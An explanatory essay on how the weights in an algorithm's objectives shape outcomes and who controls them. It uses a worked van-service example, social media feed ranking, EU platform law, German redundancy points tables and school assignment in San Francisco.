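# Democratic control of the weights in an algorithm's objectives

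## What objective weights are and what they decide

An objective weight is a number that sets how much one goal counts relative to the others when a program, or a committee with a formula, chooses among options. The usual formula is the weighted sum. Each option gets a score on each goal, the formula multiplies each score by that goal's weight, and the option with the highest total wins. Specialists call the goals objectives, and they call a program that searches for the highest total an optimiser. Public bodies have long made such choices on paper, using what is called multi-criteria decision analysis. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British public-sector decisions, gives the formula as V = (v1 × w1) + (v2 × w2) + (v3 × w3) and so on. Each v is an option's score on one objective, usually between 0 and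 100, each w is that objective's weight, and V is the option's overall value. The weights total 1.

Public services already use formulas of this kind. In the United States, the composite allocation score ranks candidates for a donor lung, as Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) describe in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*. On a smaller scale, *Dynamic routing for efficient waste collection in resource constrained societies* gave its two objectives a weight of 0.5 each, after tests of how the weights affected the result and input from stakeholders.

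The weights matter politically because the gains and losses fall on different people. In *The Political Economy of AI*, the economist Kasy (2024) assumes that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective and that the members of a society have different objectives. Such systems therefore produce winners and losers. When a system has several goals, the weights combine them into the single quantity it maximises, so changing the weights can change who loses. Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, concludes that the people affected by the decisions should have a voice in setting the objectives. Whether a community can set them in a way that governs what the system does depends on both institutions and arithmetic. The arithmetic comes first because it limits what any vote on weights can achieve.

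The word "weight" has another meaning in artificial intelligence. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, contains internal numbers, often billions of them, that engineers also call weights or parameters. An automatic training procedure sets these numbers, and hardly any of them has a meaning on its own that people could discuss in a meeting. An objective weight is a policy choice that a person writes down. There are usually only a handful, each attached to a named goal. The same system can use both kinds of weight. For example, a neural network might predict how long a passenger will wait, and an objective weight then sets how much that predicted wait counts relative to other goals.

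### Three plans for a van service

Suppose a city runs vans for residents who cannot easily reach a bus. It has three plans for where to station the vans and which calls to answer first, and it has two objectives. The first is speed, measured by the average wait over all trips. The second is evenness, measured by the gap between the average waits in the best-served and worst-served districts.

Minutes of waiting and minutes of gap are different quantities, so the city needs a rating scale for each objective that converts a raw measurement into a score from 0 to 1. For example, an average wait of 40 minutes might score 0 for speed and a wait of 20 minutes might score 1, with a straight line between them. A gap of 60 minutes might score 0 for evenness, and no gap might score 1.

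| Plan | Average wait | Gap between districts | Speed score | Evenness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 20 min | 60 min | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | 26 min | 24 min | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Even | 40 min | none | 0 | 1 |

Let w be the weight on speed, which leaves 1 − w for evenness. Fast then totals w, Even totals 1 − w, and Middle totals 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w), or 0.6 + 0.1w. Fast beats Middle when w > 0.6 + 0.1w, or w above about 0.667. Even beats Middle when 1 − w > 0.6 + 0.1w, or w below about 0.364. Middle wins between those two points.

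| Weight on speed | Fast | Middle | Even | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.70 | Even |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.60 | Middle |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.665 | 0.35 | Middle |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.666 | 0.34 | Middle |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.33 | Fast |

If residents voted to raise w from 0.40 to 0.65, the plan would not change, even though they had put much more weight on speed. Raising w from 0.66 to 0.67 would replace the plan and add 36 minutes to the gap between districts. The jumps are this large because the city has only three plans. An optimiser with thousands of timetables to choose from would respond in smaller steps, but some changes in the weight would still leave the timetable the same.

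### Why a weight means nothing without its scale

The weight can be understood as a rate of exchange between objectives. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for a lesser achievement on another. On the city's scales, a minute off the average wait adds 0.05 to the speed score, and a minute off the gap adds one sixtieth to the evenness score. A minute of average wait is therefore worth three minutes of gap at w = 0.5 and seven at w = 0.7. Moving from Middle to Fast cuts the average wait by six minutes and widens the gap by 36, which is six minutes of gap for each minute of waiting saved. A city that sets w = 0.7 accepts up to seven, so it should choose Fast, which has a total score of 0.70 compared with 0.67 for Middle.

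Suppose an engineer now redraws the speed scale so that a wait of 40 minutes still scores 0, but a score of 1 requires no wait at all. This is a reasonable way to define the scale, and it halves every speed score. Fast drops to 0.5 and Middle to 0.35, while the evenness scores and the weight of 0.7 stay the same. Middle now wins by 0.425 to 0.35. The trade-off has fallen from seven minutes of gap to three and a half, as if the residents had cut w on the old scale from 0.70 to about 0.54. To restore the trade-off they voted for, they would have to raise the weight to about 0.82.

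Even when the weights are held constant, the ranking of the options depends on the scoring scales. This property is general, and *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) points it out in the weighted averages that environmental decision-makers commonly use.

A scale can also shift when the set of options changes. Some analysts set the ends of each scale at the best and worst available options, which the Government Analysis Function calls a local scale. The van service's scales happen to be local. At w = 0.6, Middle wins. Suppose the city then withdraws Even, a losing plan. Of the two plans left, Fast is the best on speed and the worst on evenness, and Middle is the reverse, so Fast scores (1, 0) and Middle scores (0, 1). Fast now wins by 0.6 to 0.4, even though the residents' views and the two remaining plans haven't changed.

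A scale can also be curved. In the guide's example of a call centre, going from 80 to 100 calls an hour raises the score by 50 points, while going from 180 to 200 raises it by about 10. The shape of the curve reflects a judgement about what extra capacity is worth, so whoever draws it makes part of the decision that appears to come from the weights.

This undermines the most natural way of asking people for a weight, which is to ask how much more important one objective is than another. *The Weights can be Harmful* (2022), on optimisation in software engineering, describes how a stakeholder's remark that one objective is "three times more important" than another is turned into weights of 0.75 and 0.25. In the van service, a weight of 0.75 selects Fast on the first speed scale and Middle on the second, and the remark doesn't show which scale the speaker meant. The Government Analysis Function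 rejects such "simple weighting" as invalid. Its example is safety, which people may give a very high weight because everyone thinks it is important, even when the worst and best options are almost equally safe.

In theory, an objective should get more weight when its scale covers a wider range of outcomes, but in experiments people do not fully make this correction unprompted. Fischer (1995) tested three ways of asking for weights and found that when people directly stated how important an objective was, their weights did not respond to the range. *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* reports some adjustment under two other procedures, but less than the theory requires. So a city that changed its speed scale and polled residents again would probably get a weight nearer the old 0.70 than the 0.82 it needed, which would lead to a different plan.

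### The efficient frontier and constraints

None of the three van plans beats another on both objectives, so all three are on the efficient frontier, the set of options that nobody can improve on one objective without losing on another. A plan with scores of 0.6 and 0.5 would fall short of the frontier because Middle is better on both objectives, or "dominates" it. *Improving preference disaggregation in multicriteria decision making* (2023) sets out the mathematical link between the frontier and the weighted sum. As long as every weight is above zero, the option with the best total is always on the frontier. This is a merit of the method, because a community's weights then cannot select a plan that is worse than another on every objective.

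But some plans on the frontier do not win under any weights. For example, a fourth plan with an average wait of 31 minutes and a gap of 18 would score 0.45 for speed and 0.7 for evenness. No other plan dominates it, and many residents might like it. It beats Middle only if w is below 0.286 and beats Even only if w is above 0.4, so it never wins. A community that can set only the weights therefore cannot choose this plan.

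The city could choose the fourth plan by adding a constraint, a limit that the system must respect whatever the weights are. If the city rules that the gap between districts may not exceed 20 minutes, Fast and Middle are excluded, and the fourth plan beats Even at any w above 0.4. The Government Analysis Function describes the same method, in which analysts can set an absolute minimum for a criterion and screen out the options that miss it. Residents can also debate the limit as a number of minutes, without converting it to another scale.

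Constraints can also leave the weights with very little to decide. If an official caps the gap at 30 minutes among the original three plans, only Fast drops out, and Middle wins at every w above 0.364, even at w = 1, where evenness counts for nothing. If residents then vote on the weight, a landslide for speed at 0.9 gives them the plan they would have had at 0.40. The cap and the weight are both policy choices, but a consultation that asks only about the weight may give the impression that the cap is a technical matter.

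Adding up weighted scores assumes that good performance on one objective makes up for bad performance on another, and people may not share that assumption. The Government Analysis Function's guide allows the method only where the trade-off between any two objectives does not depend on how well an option does on a third. Its warning sign is a stakeholder who declines to answer and says "it depends". For example, van passengers might accept a longer wait for the sake of evenness when fares are low but refuse it when fares are high. No fixed set of weights can express that preference.

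There is some evidence that the problem arises in practice. *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives* (2026) reports interviews with eleven stakeholders about objectives that included economic performance, environmental sustainability, security of supply and the quality of stay on a campus. Most ranked economic performance first and quality of stay last, but their weights for the environment and supply differed considerably. They largely rejected what an additive model implied, even though they had supplied the weights themselves. Eleven people is a small sample, but a community could also answer every question honestly and then reject the total.

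### Four tests of meaningful control

A public vote on a weight is easy to hold, but the van service shows several ways it can fail to give a community meaningful control. Control is meaningful if the community could choose the objectives as well as their weights, if it understood the consequences, and if its choice changed outcomes and stayed in force.

*Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* (2022) places the power with whoever designs the objective function, the formula that the optimiser maximises, and this is why people demand a say over the objectives. In the van service, an average over all trips gives busy districts the most influence on the speed score. A resident of a remote district might prefer a third objective, the wait in the worst-served district, which no value of w can add. Leaving out an objective can also make a good option look bad. In the Government Analysis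 Function's worked example, other options beat two of the options on every criterion in the table, but the guide advises against dropping those two because the table leaves out cost.

Much of this selection happens in the translation from words to mathematics. *An Auxiliary Hybrid Heuristic Approach for Objective Function Design Evaluation*, a paper on train scheduling, describes how practitioners usually name the main criteria broadly and modellers then turn some of them into terms of a weighted sum. *Achievement and Fragility of Long-term Equitability* proposes adding a term that measures how dissatisfied each community is relative to its neighbours, which the system would learn from surveys. The objective would then include residents' dissatisfaction, but somebody must still decide how much it counts against the wishes of the funding agencies.

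The economist Autor (2026), in a review of Kasy's book, argues that ordinary people are equipped to make such choices. He says that what matters for governance is which objective the system maximises, on what data and over what choices, and that informed citizens can understand those questions. This is an argument, not an experimental result, and it depends heavily on citizens being informed. Residents choosing between weights of 0.40 and 0.65 need to know that both give the same plan for their vans. More generally, they need to understand the waits and gaps that each choice would bring. Papalexopoulos and colleagues hold that people typically find it more intuitive to debate outcomes than weights.

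The choice changed outcomes only if the service differs from what the operator would have run without it. If the operator would have run the vans at w = 0.5, any result between 0.364 and 0.667 leaves the service unchanged. Residents may agree with the operator, so an unchanged service is not necessarily a failure. It is a failure when no result available to residents could have changed the plan, for example because the ballot offers only values between 0.40 and 0.65 or because a constraint has already removed the alternative.

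The residents' choice must hold after the vote. An operator can overrule it openly by changing w. It can also leave w = 0.70 on the city's website and change the speed scale, so that residents who chose Fast get the service that Middle would have given them.

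## How companies choose weights, and how a council's choice differs

A van operator that changes a weight after residents have voted on it goes back on a public decision, but a company that runs a social media feed has usually made no such commitment, and its staff can change the weights at any time. A feed is the ordered list of posts or videos that a user sees when opening the service. The company's software predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or report each item, multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and ranks the items by their totals. The van service uses the same kind of weighted sum, with waits and gaps instead of likes and replies. Staff choose the weights using experiments on users, business targets and their own judgement. Most of this happens out of public view, but leaks, interviews and published code have revealed parts of the process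 at Facebook, YouTube and X.

### Facebook's points for reactions, comments and shares

In 2016 Facebook added five emoji reactions to its like button: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report on internal documents, found that from 2017 the ranking algorithm counted each reaction as five likes. According to Nieman Lab (2021), people were talking to each other less on the service, and the company took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a stronger impression, because reacting took an extra step. The number five reflected staff's judgement of what a click meant, but people can also use reactions to show dislike, as Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, acknowledged. When a user pressed "angry" to object to a post, the algorithm counted it in the post's favour as much as five likes.

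A larger change followed in January 2018. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, reconstructs it from Facebook's posts and investor calls. The company's researchers had argued that people tend to feel better when they exchange messages and comments with friends, and worse when they only scroll. Zuckerberg then told his product teams to aim for "more meaningful social interactions" instead of relevant content. To measure these interactions, the company asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful. Engineers built a model to predict whether a post would lead to such an interaction and added its prediction to the ranking formula.

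The Wall Street Journal reported the point values in September 2021, also from internal documents. A like earned one point, a reaction or a share without added text earned five, and a substantial comment or share earned 30. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before those multipliers, a post with 100 likes would total 100 points, and a post with ten reactions and two substantial comments would total 110. An argument can produce substantial comments as easily as a friendly exchange can. According to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked material, the 2018 change brought users more posts from friends and family but led to a surge of divisive content, and the company later changed the formula again.

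Facebook accepted a drop in the time people spent on its service to pursue its new goal. It told investors that changes to its video recommendations had cut that time by about 5 per cent in the last quarter of 2017, or 50 million hours a day. Stray takes this as a sign that the new objective had a substantial weight. The drop also counts against the view that a company always picks the weights that hold attention longest. But the lost time was the only result Facebook disclosed. By 2020 it had not published how much meaningful interactions had risen, or whether anybody felt better.

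Some employees challenged the weights. One, playing devil's advocate, asked what counting reactions as five likes would do to the feed, and the company's integrity teams warned about amplifying anger. Nieman Lab says managers had a mixed record of responding to such concerns. About four years after the reactions appeared, the company cut the weight of "angry" to zero and counted "love" and "sad" as two likes each, according to Input's *Facebook weighed emoji reactions much heavier than a 'Like'*. Input attributes the decision to evidence that users disliked seeing angry reactions, rather than to concern about their effect on society.

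Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects to the Washington Post's emphasis on anger, because Facebook gave all the new emojis the higher weight and didn't intend the consequences. This is a fair defence of Facebook's motives, but it doesn't answer the complaint about control, since Stray found no record that Facebook had consulted the users it hoped to benefit.

### Watch time and satisfaction at YouTube

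YouTube chose its weights through a long series of experiments aimed at a single target. In 2011, when its engineers were building the system that suggests which video to watch next, Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive, urged the company to judge the system by watch time instead of the number of views. He argued, in a passage Stray quotes from John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, that a viewer who watches seven minutes of a ten-minute video is happier than one who watches all of a one-minute video. The company later set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. Engineers looked for changes that would raise watch time by as little as 0.2 per cent, and in 2016 they found about 150. If each had added only 0.2 per cent, together they would have added about 35 per cent, but no public meeting could examine that many small changes in a year.

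A short experiment can also point to the wrong choice. YouTube once stopped recommending tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks watch time had fallen by half a per cent. Managers kept the policy because they thought it better for viewers. After three months, watch time in the affected group had risen above its old level. If YouTube had strictly followed the three-week result, it would have brought the videos back, so the better outcome depended on managers willing to overrule their own measure.

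From 2015 YouTube added measures of satisfaction, taken from surveys about particular recommendations. Its owner, Google, explained that people who watch for longer do not always have a good experience. In a 2019 paper, Zhao and other Google engineers divided the system's objectives into engagement, such as clicks, and satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. Staff tuned the weights on these objectives by hand.

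A viewer who reports dissatisfaction in these surveys changes a video's satisfaction score but does not decide how much satisfaction should count against watch time. Passengers on the city's vans would be in the same position if they filled in a questionnaire about their waits while the operator alone set w. Stray calls what Facebook and YouTube did algorithmic management, and does not think it amounts to governance by society.

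### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has published more of its ranking code than most companies. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, judged its first release, in 2023, to be heavily redacted and incomplete. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, an unofficial account by helloai, lists some weights from that older system, including about −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author then engages with. If these weights multiply predicted probabilities, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report lowers a post's score by 0.369 points, and a chance of about one in 200 of such a reply offsets that. Figures like these let people outside the company argue about specific choices, such as how much power a report should have over what other people see.

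X released code for its current feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, had promised ten days earlier to release the code and to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The new system relies on a large neural network called Phoenix. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* explains that Phoenix computes a weighted sum of predicted behaviour, but that outsiders cannot tell which user interactions X trained it on, or from what period. In May 2026, X added a version of the model that outsiders can run. The weights in the live service may still differ from those in any published code.

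The new design also makes the objective weights less informative. The older system contained hundreds of signals that engineers had defined by hand, and a reader could examine them one by one. The company says it has removed them all, so the predictions now come from the network's internal numbers. The public could learn from a complete list of objective weights how much a predicted reply counts, but not why the system predicts that a particular user will reply to a particular post.

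heise online connects the release to pressure from regulators. In December 2025 the European Union fined X 120 million euros for failures of transparency. The fine did not concern the ranking code, but heise online suggests that X may have published the code to answer the general charge that it lacks transparency. Publication gives readers no role in setting the weights.

### What Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires

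Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, covers ranking on online platforms, except those run by small firms. A platform that recommends content must set out the main parameters of its system in its terms and conditions, in plain language, along with any options users have to change or influence them. The explanation must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must let users choose one and switch at any time, through a control they can reach directly from where the ranking appears.

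Weights determine relative importance, but Article 27 requires a platform only to give reasons for it, not to publish any numbers. A company could state that replies count for more than likes because they show stronger interest, without saying whether they count for twice as much or thirty times as much. Article 27 also does not require a platform to offer more than one ordering, though Article 38 requires the largest platforms to provide at least one option that does not rely on profiling, the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. Article 27 does not require a company to consult users or obtain anyone's agreement before it changes a weight.

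A right to choose among options also has limits where the effects are collective. Stray expects most users to leave most settings at their defaults, so whoever sets the defaults decides for the majority. The settings must be few enough for a person to manage, which rules out fine distinctions. Even if every user got the feed they wanted, the result could still be bad for the community, and some of the people affected may not be users. Stray's example is a navigation service that sends cars down a previously quiet street, where giving drivers a settings menu does not help the residents.

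### Points for redundancies in German workplaces

German employment law goes further than Article 27 because it lets an elected body refuse to approve the numbers themselves. The Federal Employment Agency's text of the Dismissal Protection Act, *Kündigungsschutzgesetz (KSchG)*, names four factors that an employer must take sufficiently into account when choosing whom to dismiss for business reasons: length of service, age, dependants and severe disability. According to *Agenda 2010 Reform of German Labour Law*, Parliament restricted the test to these four from 2004 to give employers more legal certainty. An employer may exempt people from this selection if the business particularly needs their skills or performance.

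The Act does not fix how much each factor counts, and many employers settle this with a table of points. A second law, the Works Constitution Act, gives a say in that table to the works council, which the employees of a workplace elect to represent them. In the Federal Ministry of Justice's English text, section 95 requires the council's approval for any guidelines on selecting employees for dismissal. Krause (2012), in *Kollektives Arbeitsrecht III*, records a July 2005 ruling that applied section 95 to points tables, including a table for a single round of dismissals. If the employer and the council cannot agree, the employer may go to a conciliation committee, which has equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision then takes the place of an agreement. In a workplace with more than 500 employees, the council can also demand guidelines where the employer has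 none.

The same rights apply when an employer uses artificial intelligence to draft the guidelines. *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, advises employers that the rights may also apply when AI carries out the guidelines. A council that has to assess such a system can call in an expert, and the employer cannot dispute that one is needed, because the Act treats the expert as necessary.

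*6 AZR 854/11* (2013), a judgment of Germany's Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht), contains one complete table. In February 2010, the administrator of an insolvent car-parts maker and the works council agreed to dismiss 48 of the 509 employees at one site. They also agreed to use these points to compare people in similar jobs, with a higher total giving more protection from dismissal.

| Factor | Points |
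|---|---|
| Age | 1 for each completed year, up to 55 |
| Length of service | 1 for each completed year, 2 for each year from the eleventh, up to 70 |
| Dependants | 8 for being married, 4 for each child |
| Disability | 5 for a severe disability up to grade 50 or equivalent status, 1 more for each further 10 grades |

This table avoids the scale problem that arose in the van service. It assigns a number to each year, marriage or child, which fixes the weight and the scale together and lets anyone read off the trade-offs. A child counts for as much as four years of age, or two years of service after the tenth. An employer who wanted to change a scale would have to rewrite the table, and the council would notice.

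The consequences are also easy to calculate. Suppose a company must dismiss one of two employees. A single man of 45 with ten years' service has 55 points. A married woman of 33 with eight years' service and one child has 53, so she loses her job. If the council had obtained seven points for a child instead of four, she would have 56 and he would be dismissed instead.

### How far the courts review the points

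An employee has three weeks from the written notice to contest a dismissal in court. The employer must explain its selection on request, but the employee has to prove the facts that make the selection unfair. If the employer and a works council have agreed on the weighting, section 1(4) of the Dismissal Protection Act allows the court to review it only for gross error. The Bundesarbeitsgericht considers a weighting grossly wrong if it lacks all balance because it ignores a factor or gives one clearly too little or too much importance.

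That leaves a wide range of permissible numbers. A 1990 ruling, summarised in Haufe's *Soziale Auswahl bei Kündigungen mit Hilfe eines Punkteschemas*, accepted a table that valued age and service about equally. The 2013 judgment accepted one that gave extra credit to service after ten years. It also confirmed that a table no longer has to allow for a final review of each case. Within this range, the council's bargaining decides outcomes, and a court will not substitute its own view of how much a child or a year of service should count.

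The courts are just as reluctant to intervene over small differences in the totals. In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 405/06* (2008), a woman with 56 points lost her job while a competing colleague with 54.75 kept theirs. The court considered the gap too small to make the selection grossly wrong.

The 2013 case tested whether the people who agree on the numbers must follow them. An unmarried toolmaker, born in 1970 and with the firm since October 1998, had 51 points. A colleague in the same group had 49, so under the table the colleague should have been dismissed first. The administrator and the works council put the toolmaker on the dismissal list instead. The administrator said both sides had thought the toolmaker was the easiest to spare, given his performance and attitude to work. The administrator also claimed that they had intended to allow discretion of up to ten points, although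 the table didn't mention any.

Two lower courts found for the toolmaker, but the Bundesarbeitsgericht set their rulings aside. It agreed that the table bound the employer, but held that the employer and the council, having made the table together, could also agree to depart from it, even in the same document. It also held that a difference of two points did not make the outcome grossly wrong. The agreed weights therefore protected employees against an employer acting alone, but gave them much less protection when the council agreed to the departure.

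The court was stricter about the scheme's age bands. The administrator and the council had divided the toolmaker's group of 22 into five age bands and spread four dismissals over them, so he competed only with the six others aged 35 to 44. Such a band acts as a constraint, because it determines which employees are compared before anyone adds up their points. The law allows age bands that preserve a balanced workforce, but here the youngest and oldest bands lost nobody and the age structure shifted. The court told the lower court to judge the selection again without the bands, and to consider whether the employer should have compared the toolmaker with three people who had only recently received their contracts.

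Judges sometimes overturn a selection. In *2 AZR 478/13* (March 2015), the Bundesarbeitsgericht held that a dismissal was socially unjustified and therefore invalid.

### The two ways of deciding compared

A works council has a clearer mandate than a company's ranking team, since employees elect it and a statute gives it a right of approval. But the mandate is narrow because Parliament chose the four factors. A council can bargain over the points for a child but cannot add points for debts or high rent. If negotiations fail, the deciding vote may belong to the chair of the conciliation committee, whom the employees did not elect. Facebook's staff, by contrast, chose both the objective and the points, under managers who answer to the company's owners.

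The company knows much more about its system than its users do, while the law is meant to give the works council the same information as the employer. At the car-parts firm, the council had the age, service, dependants and disability status of every employee, so it could have worked out who would lose a job under any set of points. Facebook's users couldn't have done this for the feed even with the full list of points, because they didn't have the predictions that the points were multiplied by. The danger of full information is that people who can see the names while they bargain can choose weights to get the result they want for particular people.

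Company staff can revise a weight much faster than a council can. YouTube, for example, made 150 improvements in a year. Stray points out that this speed is useful because people learn to exploit any fixed measure, and because the world it measures changes. Many machine-learning models stopped working at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. Negotiated weights take longer to change, but even the national weights for donor lungs in the United States changed in 2025. Companies also don't always act as quickly as they can. Facebook took years to cut the value of an angry reaction, although it could have done so in an afternoon.

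Employees are in a stronger position than users to contest a result. If an employer ignores an agreed guideline when dismissing someone, the works council can object within a week. If the employee then sues, the employer must normally keep them in the job until the case ends. Users of a feed have no comparable claim over a weight they think is harmful. The public learned Facebook's point values from leaked documents, four years after the company began to use them.

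Companies and councils also differ in who bears the losses from their weights. In a redundancy, the table moves a loss from one employee to another, and both belong to the group that elected the council. The table mostly doesn't apply to council members, because the Dismissal Protection Act bars their ordinary dismissal except in special cases such as the closure of the workplace. This protection lets them oppose the employer without fear, but it also means the points they negotiate will rarely count against them. A company bears some of the loss from its own weights when people spend less time on its service, but hardly any of the loss to people who never use it.

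There is a serious case for letting companies choose the weights. Engineers understand how the parts of the system interact, and they can try a weight on part of the audience and see what happens, which a council cannot do by bargaining. Dissatisfied users can also leave a platform much more easily than an employee can change employers, so it is reasonable for the law to give employees stronger rights than it gives users. But users who leave lose contact with friends who stay, and the feed can still affect their town or country.

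Clicks are also weak evidence that people approve of the weights. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media*, a review of research on online platforms, reports that most US users, across political and demographic groups, choose more accurate, nuanced and friendly content when researchers ask them. Such content rarely spreads widely by itself. The review suggests asking people in advance and in general terms, instead of inferring their preferences from careless scrolling. But general answers could also be misread, because they do not determine a weight until somebody has chosen the scales.

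A council can fail its community too. If long-serving employees dominate a works council, they have an interest in awarding generous points for service, and the gross-error test would leave them plenty of room to do so. A council may also come to share management's outlook. The toolmaker's elected representatives signed a list with his name on it, although their own table gave him more points than his colleague. This does not prove that they had adopted management's view. How well a council serves its community depends largely on how the community selects it and whether anyone can make it follow the weights it has set.

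### Public input at AI companies

Companies that build language models have tried something between these two arrangements. A language model is a neural network that produces text, and its developer trains it to prefer some kinds of answer over others. In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, to draw up a set of principles from the public. Anthropic calls these principles a constitution, and the model uses them during training to judge and revise its own answers. About 1,000 Americans proposed statements on an online platform and voted on whether they agreed with other people's. The organisers kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates and reworded the remaining statements as instructions. About half of the resulting content overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written.

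Anthropic then trained one model on the public version and another on its own version. The model trained on the public version showed less social bias on a standard test and scored about the same in mathematics and general knowledge. It was a research model and did not replace the commercial one. The exercise's one documented effect on a product came in 2024, when Anthropic added a principle from the public version, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models.

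In August 2025, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported on an exercise it called "collective alignment", in which it surveyed more than 1,000 people in several countries about how its models should behave. Participants ranked alternative answers to sensitive questions, and staff compared the rankings with the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants. The rankings largely matched the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes to the document where they differed.

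Participants did not set numerical weights in either exercise. Anthropic's participants voted on sentences, and a vote for both honesty and kindness does not determine which should give way when they conflict. OpenAI's rankings came closer, because a person who repeatedly prefers a blunt answer to a gentle one gives some evidence of how they weigh bluntness against gentleness. Analysts can estimate weights from such choices, but OpenAI used the rankings to revise a document. Both companies decided which suggestions to adopt and how to train the model on them, and neither had given participants a power of approval like the one in section 95. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new and much longer constitution for Claude, which its own staff wrote after taking comments from outside experts.

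## Deciding which choices are open, and who makes them

Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public how their models should behave, but not whether to build them. Consultations on weights often start just as late. Before residents in the van example can vote on w, somebody has decided that a program will plan the service, which objectives count, how to measure each one, which limits the program must respect and which plans are feasible. Political scientists call power over these earlier decisions control of the agenda, and whoever has it can often determine the result without changing the weights.

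### Decisions that come before the weights

An objective that nobody lists has a weight of zero. Suppose only a few of the city's vans can carry a wheelchair, so the service refuses some bookings. The Fast plan keeps those vans at a central depot and refuses 5 per cent of wheelchair bookings, while Middle refuses 21 per cent and Even 15 per cent. If the city made refusals a third objective, with 25 per cent scoring 0 and 5 per cent scoring 1, Fast would score 1, Middle 0.2 and Even 0.5. The table gives the plans' totals when speed and evenness split the remaining weight equally.

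| Weight on refusals | Fast | Middle | Even | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | Middle |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.605 | 0.50 | Middle |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | Fast |

When refusals are not on the list, the program computes the same totals as in the top row. Middle wins comfortably, although a weight of 0.16 on refusals would make Fast win instead. Residents who care about wheelchair users could still get Fast by voting for a high weight on speed, but they would have to know that favoring speed also helps wheelchair users, and they would be misstating what they want. A published weight of zero on refusals would at least prompt somebody to ask about it.

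People who have run into a problem themselves are more likely to notice when it is missing from the list. In *Expressiveness, Cost, and Collectivism*, Robertson, Albiston and colleagues mention a study of how conferences choose student volunteers. One participant suggested giving priority to students who need a visa to travel, and pointed out that organisers who had never needed one might not think of it.

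The choice of measurement can do as much damage as an omission. An average wait over completed trips excludes passengers who were refused. If 90 passengers wait 20 minutes and 10 on remote streets wait 80, the average is 26 minutes. An operator that refused those 10 would cut the average to 20 and raise its speed score from 0.7 to 1, without any change to the weights the residents had approved.

Some matters do not belong among the weighted objectives because law or rights forbid trading them. If the law obliges the city to serve wheelchair users on equal terms, refusals need a limit, and faster service cannot justify an exception. Similarly, better fraud detection could not have made up for the legal breach in SyRI, a secret Dutch government system that had combined citizens' data from many databases since 2014 to look for welfare fraud. Civil rights activists went to court and got it banned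 (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

Many other constraints are ordinary policy choices, like the cap on the gap between districts. An official who calls three plans "feasible" may be assuming a budget that the city could raise. One more driver might make a fourth plan possible. Residents can argue about such limits only if they know whether each one comes from a statute, a budget or somebody's preference.

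The decision to build the system comes first, and a vote on weights cannot reverse it. No value of w would leave the dispatchers planning the routes. Robertson and colleagues report a similar complaint from earlier research on participation, that organisers often presume there must be a technical solution and let people adjust only its details.

### School choice in San Francisco

A system can collect everybody's preferences and still leave people unable to contest its design. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, make this argument about the program that San Francisco's school district introduced in 2011 to assign children to schools. Families ranked as many schools as they liked, from a list that included 72 elementary schools. A matching algorithm then assigned places, satisfying the rankings as efficiently as the number of seats allowed. When a school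 had too many applicants, the district gave priority to certain categories, such as younger siblings of current pupils, and broke ties by lottery.

The district wanted diverse classrooms and equal access to good schools, but segregation increased and families found the process hard to navigate. In 2018 the school board voted to redesign the system.

Robertson and Salehi trace the failure partly to how families form their preferences. The usual theory assumes that a family already knows how much it values each school. In interviews, parents described school tours, disorganised websites and advice from friends. White, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools they saw as the best, and these often had more white, well-off pupils. The rankings therefore carried existing prejudices into the assignment, and families with little time had less chance to work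 out what they wanted.

A ranking also leaves out most of what a family needs. A parent without a car may rank a nearby school first because no school bus runs to a better one, but the district sees only the ranking. Parents also cannot use a ranking of existing schools to express the demand of the African American Parent Advisory Council, which asked for high-quality programmes in neighbourhoods with few resources so that children would not have to leave their communities for a good school.

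The most fundamental objection is to the objective itself. The algorithm treats an assignment as ideal when every child gets their first choice, but San Francisco's schools would have remained heavily segregated even then. The district gave priority to children from areas with the lowest-performing schools. Most of those eligible got their first choice, yet many of them still enrolled in under-served schools. Judged by the percentage of first choices granted, this would have counted as a success. Robertson and Salehi argue that relying too much on individual preferences created "only a facade of democracy".

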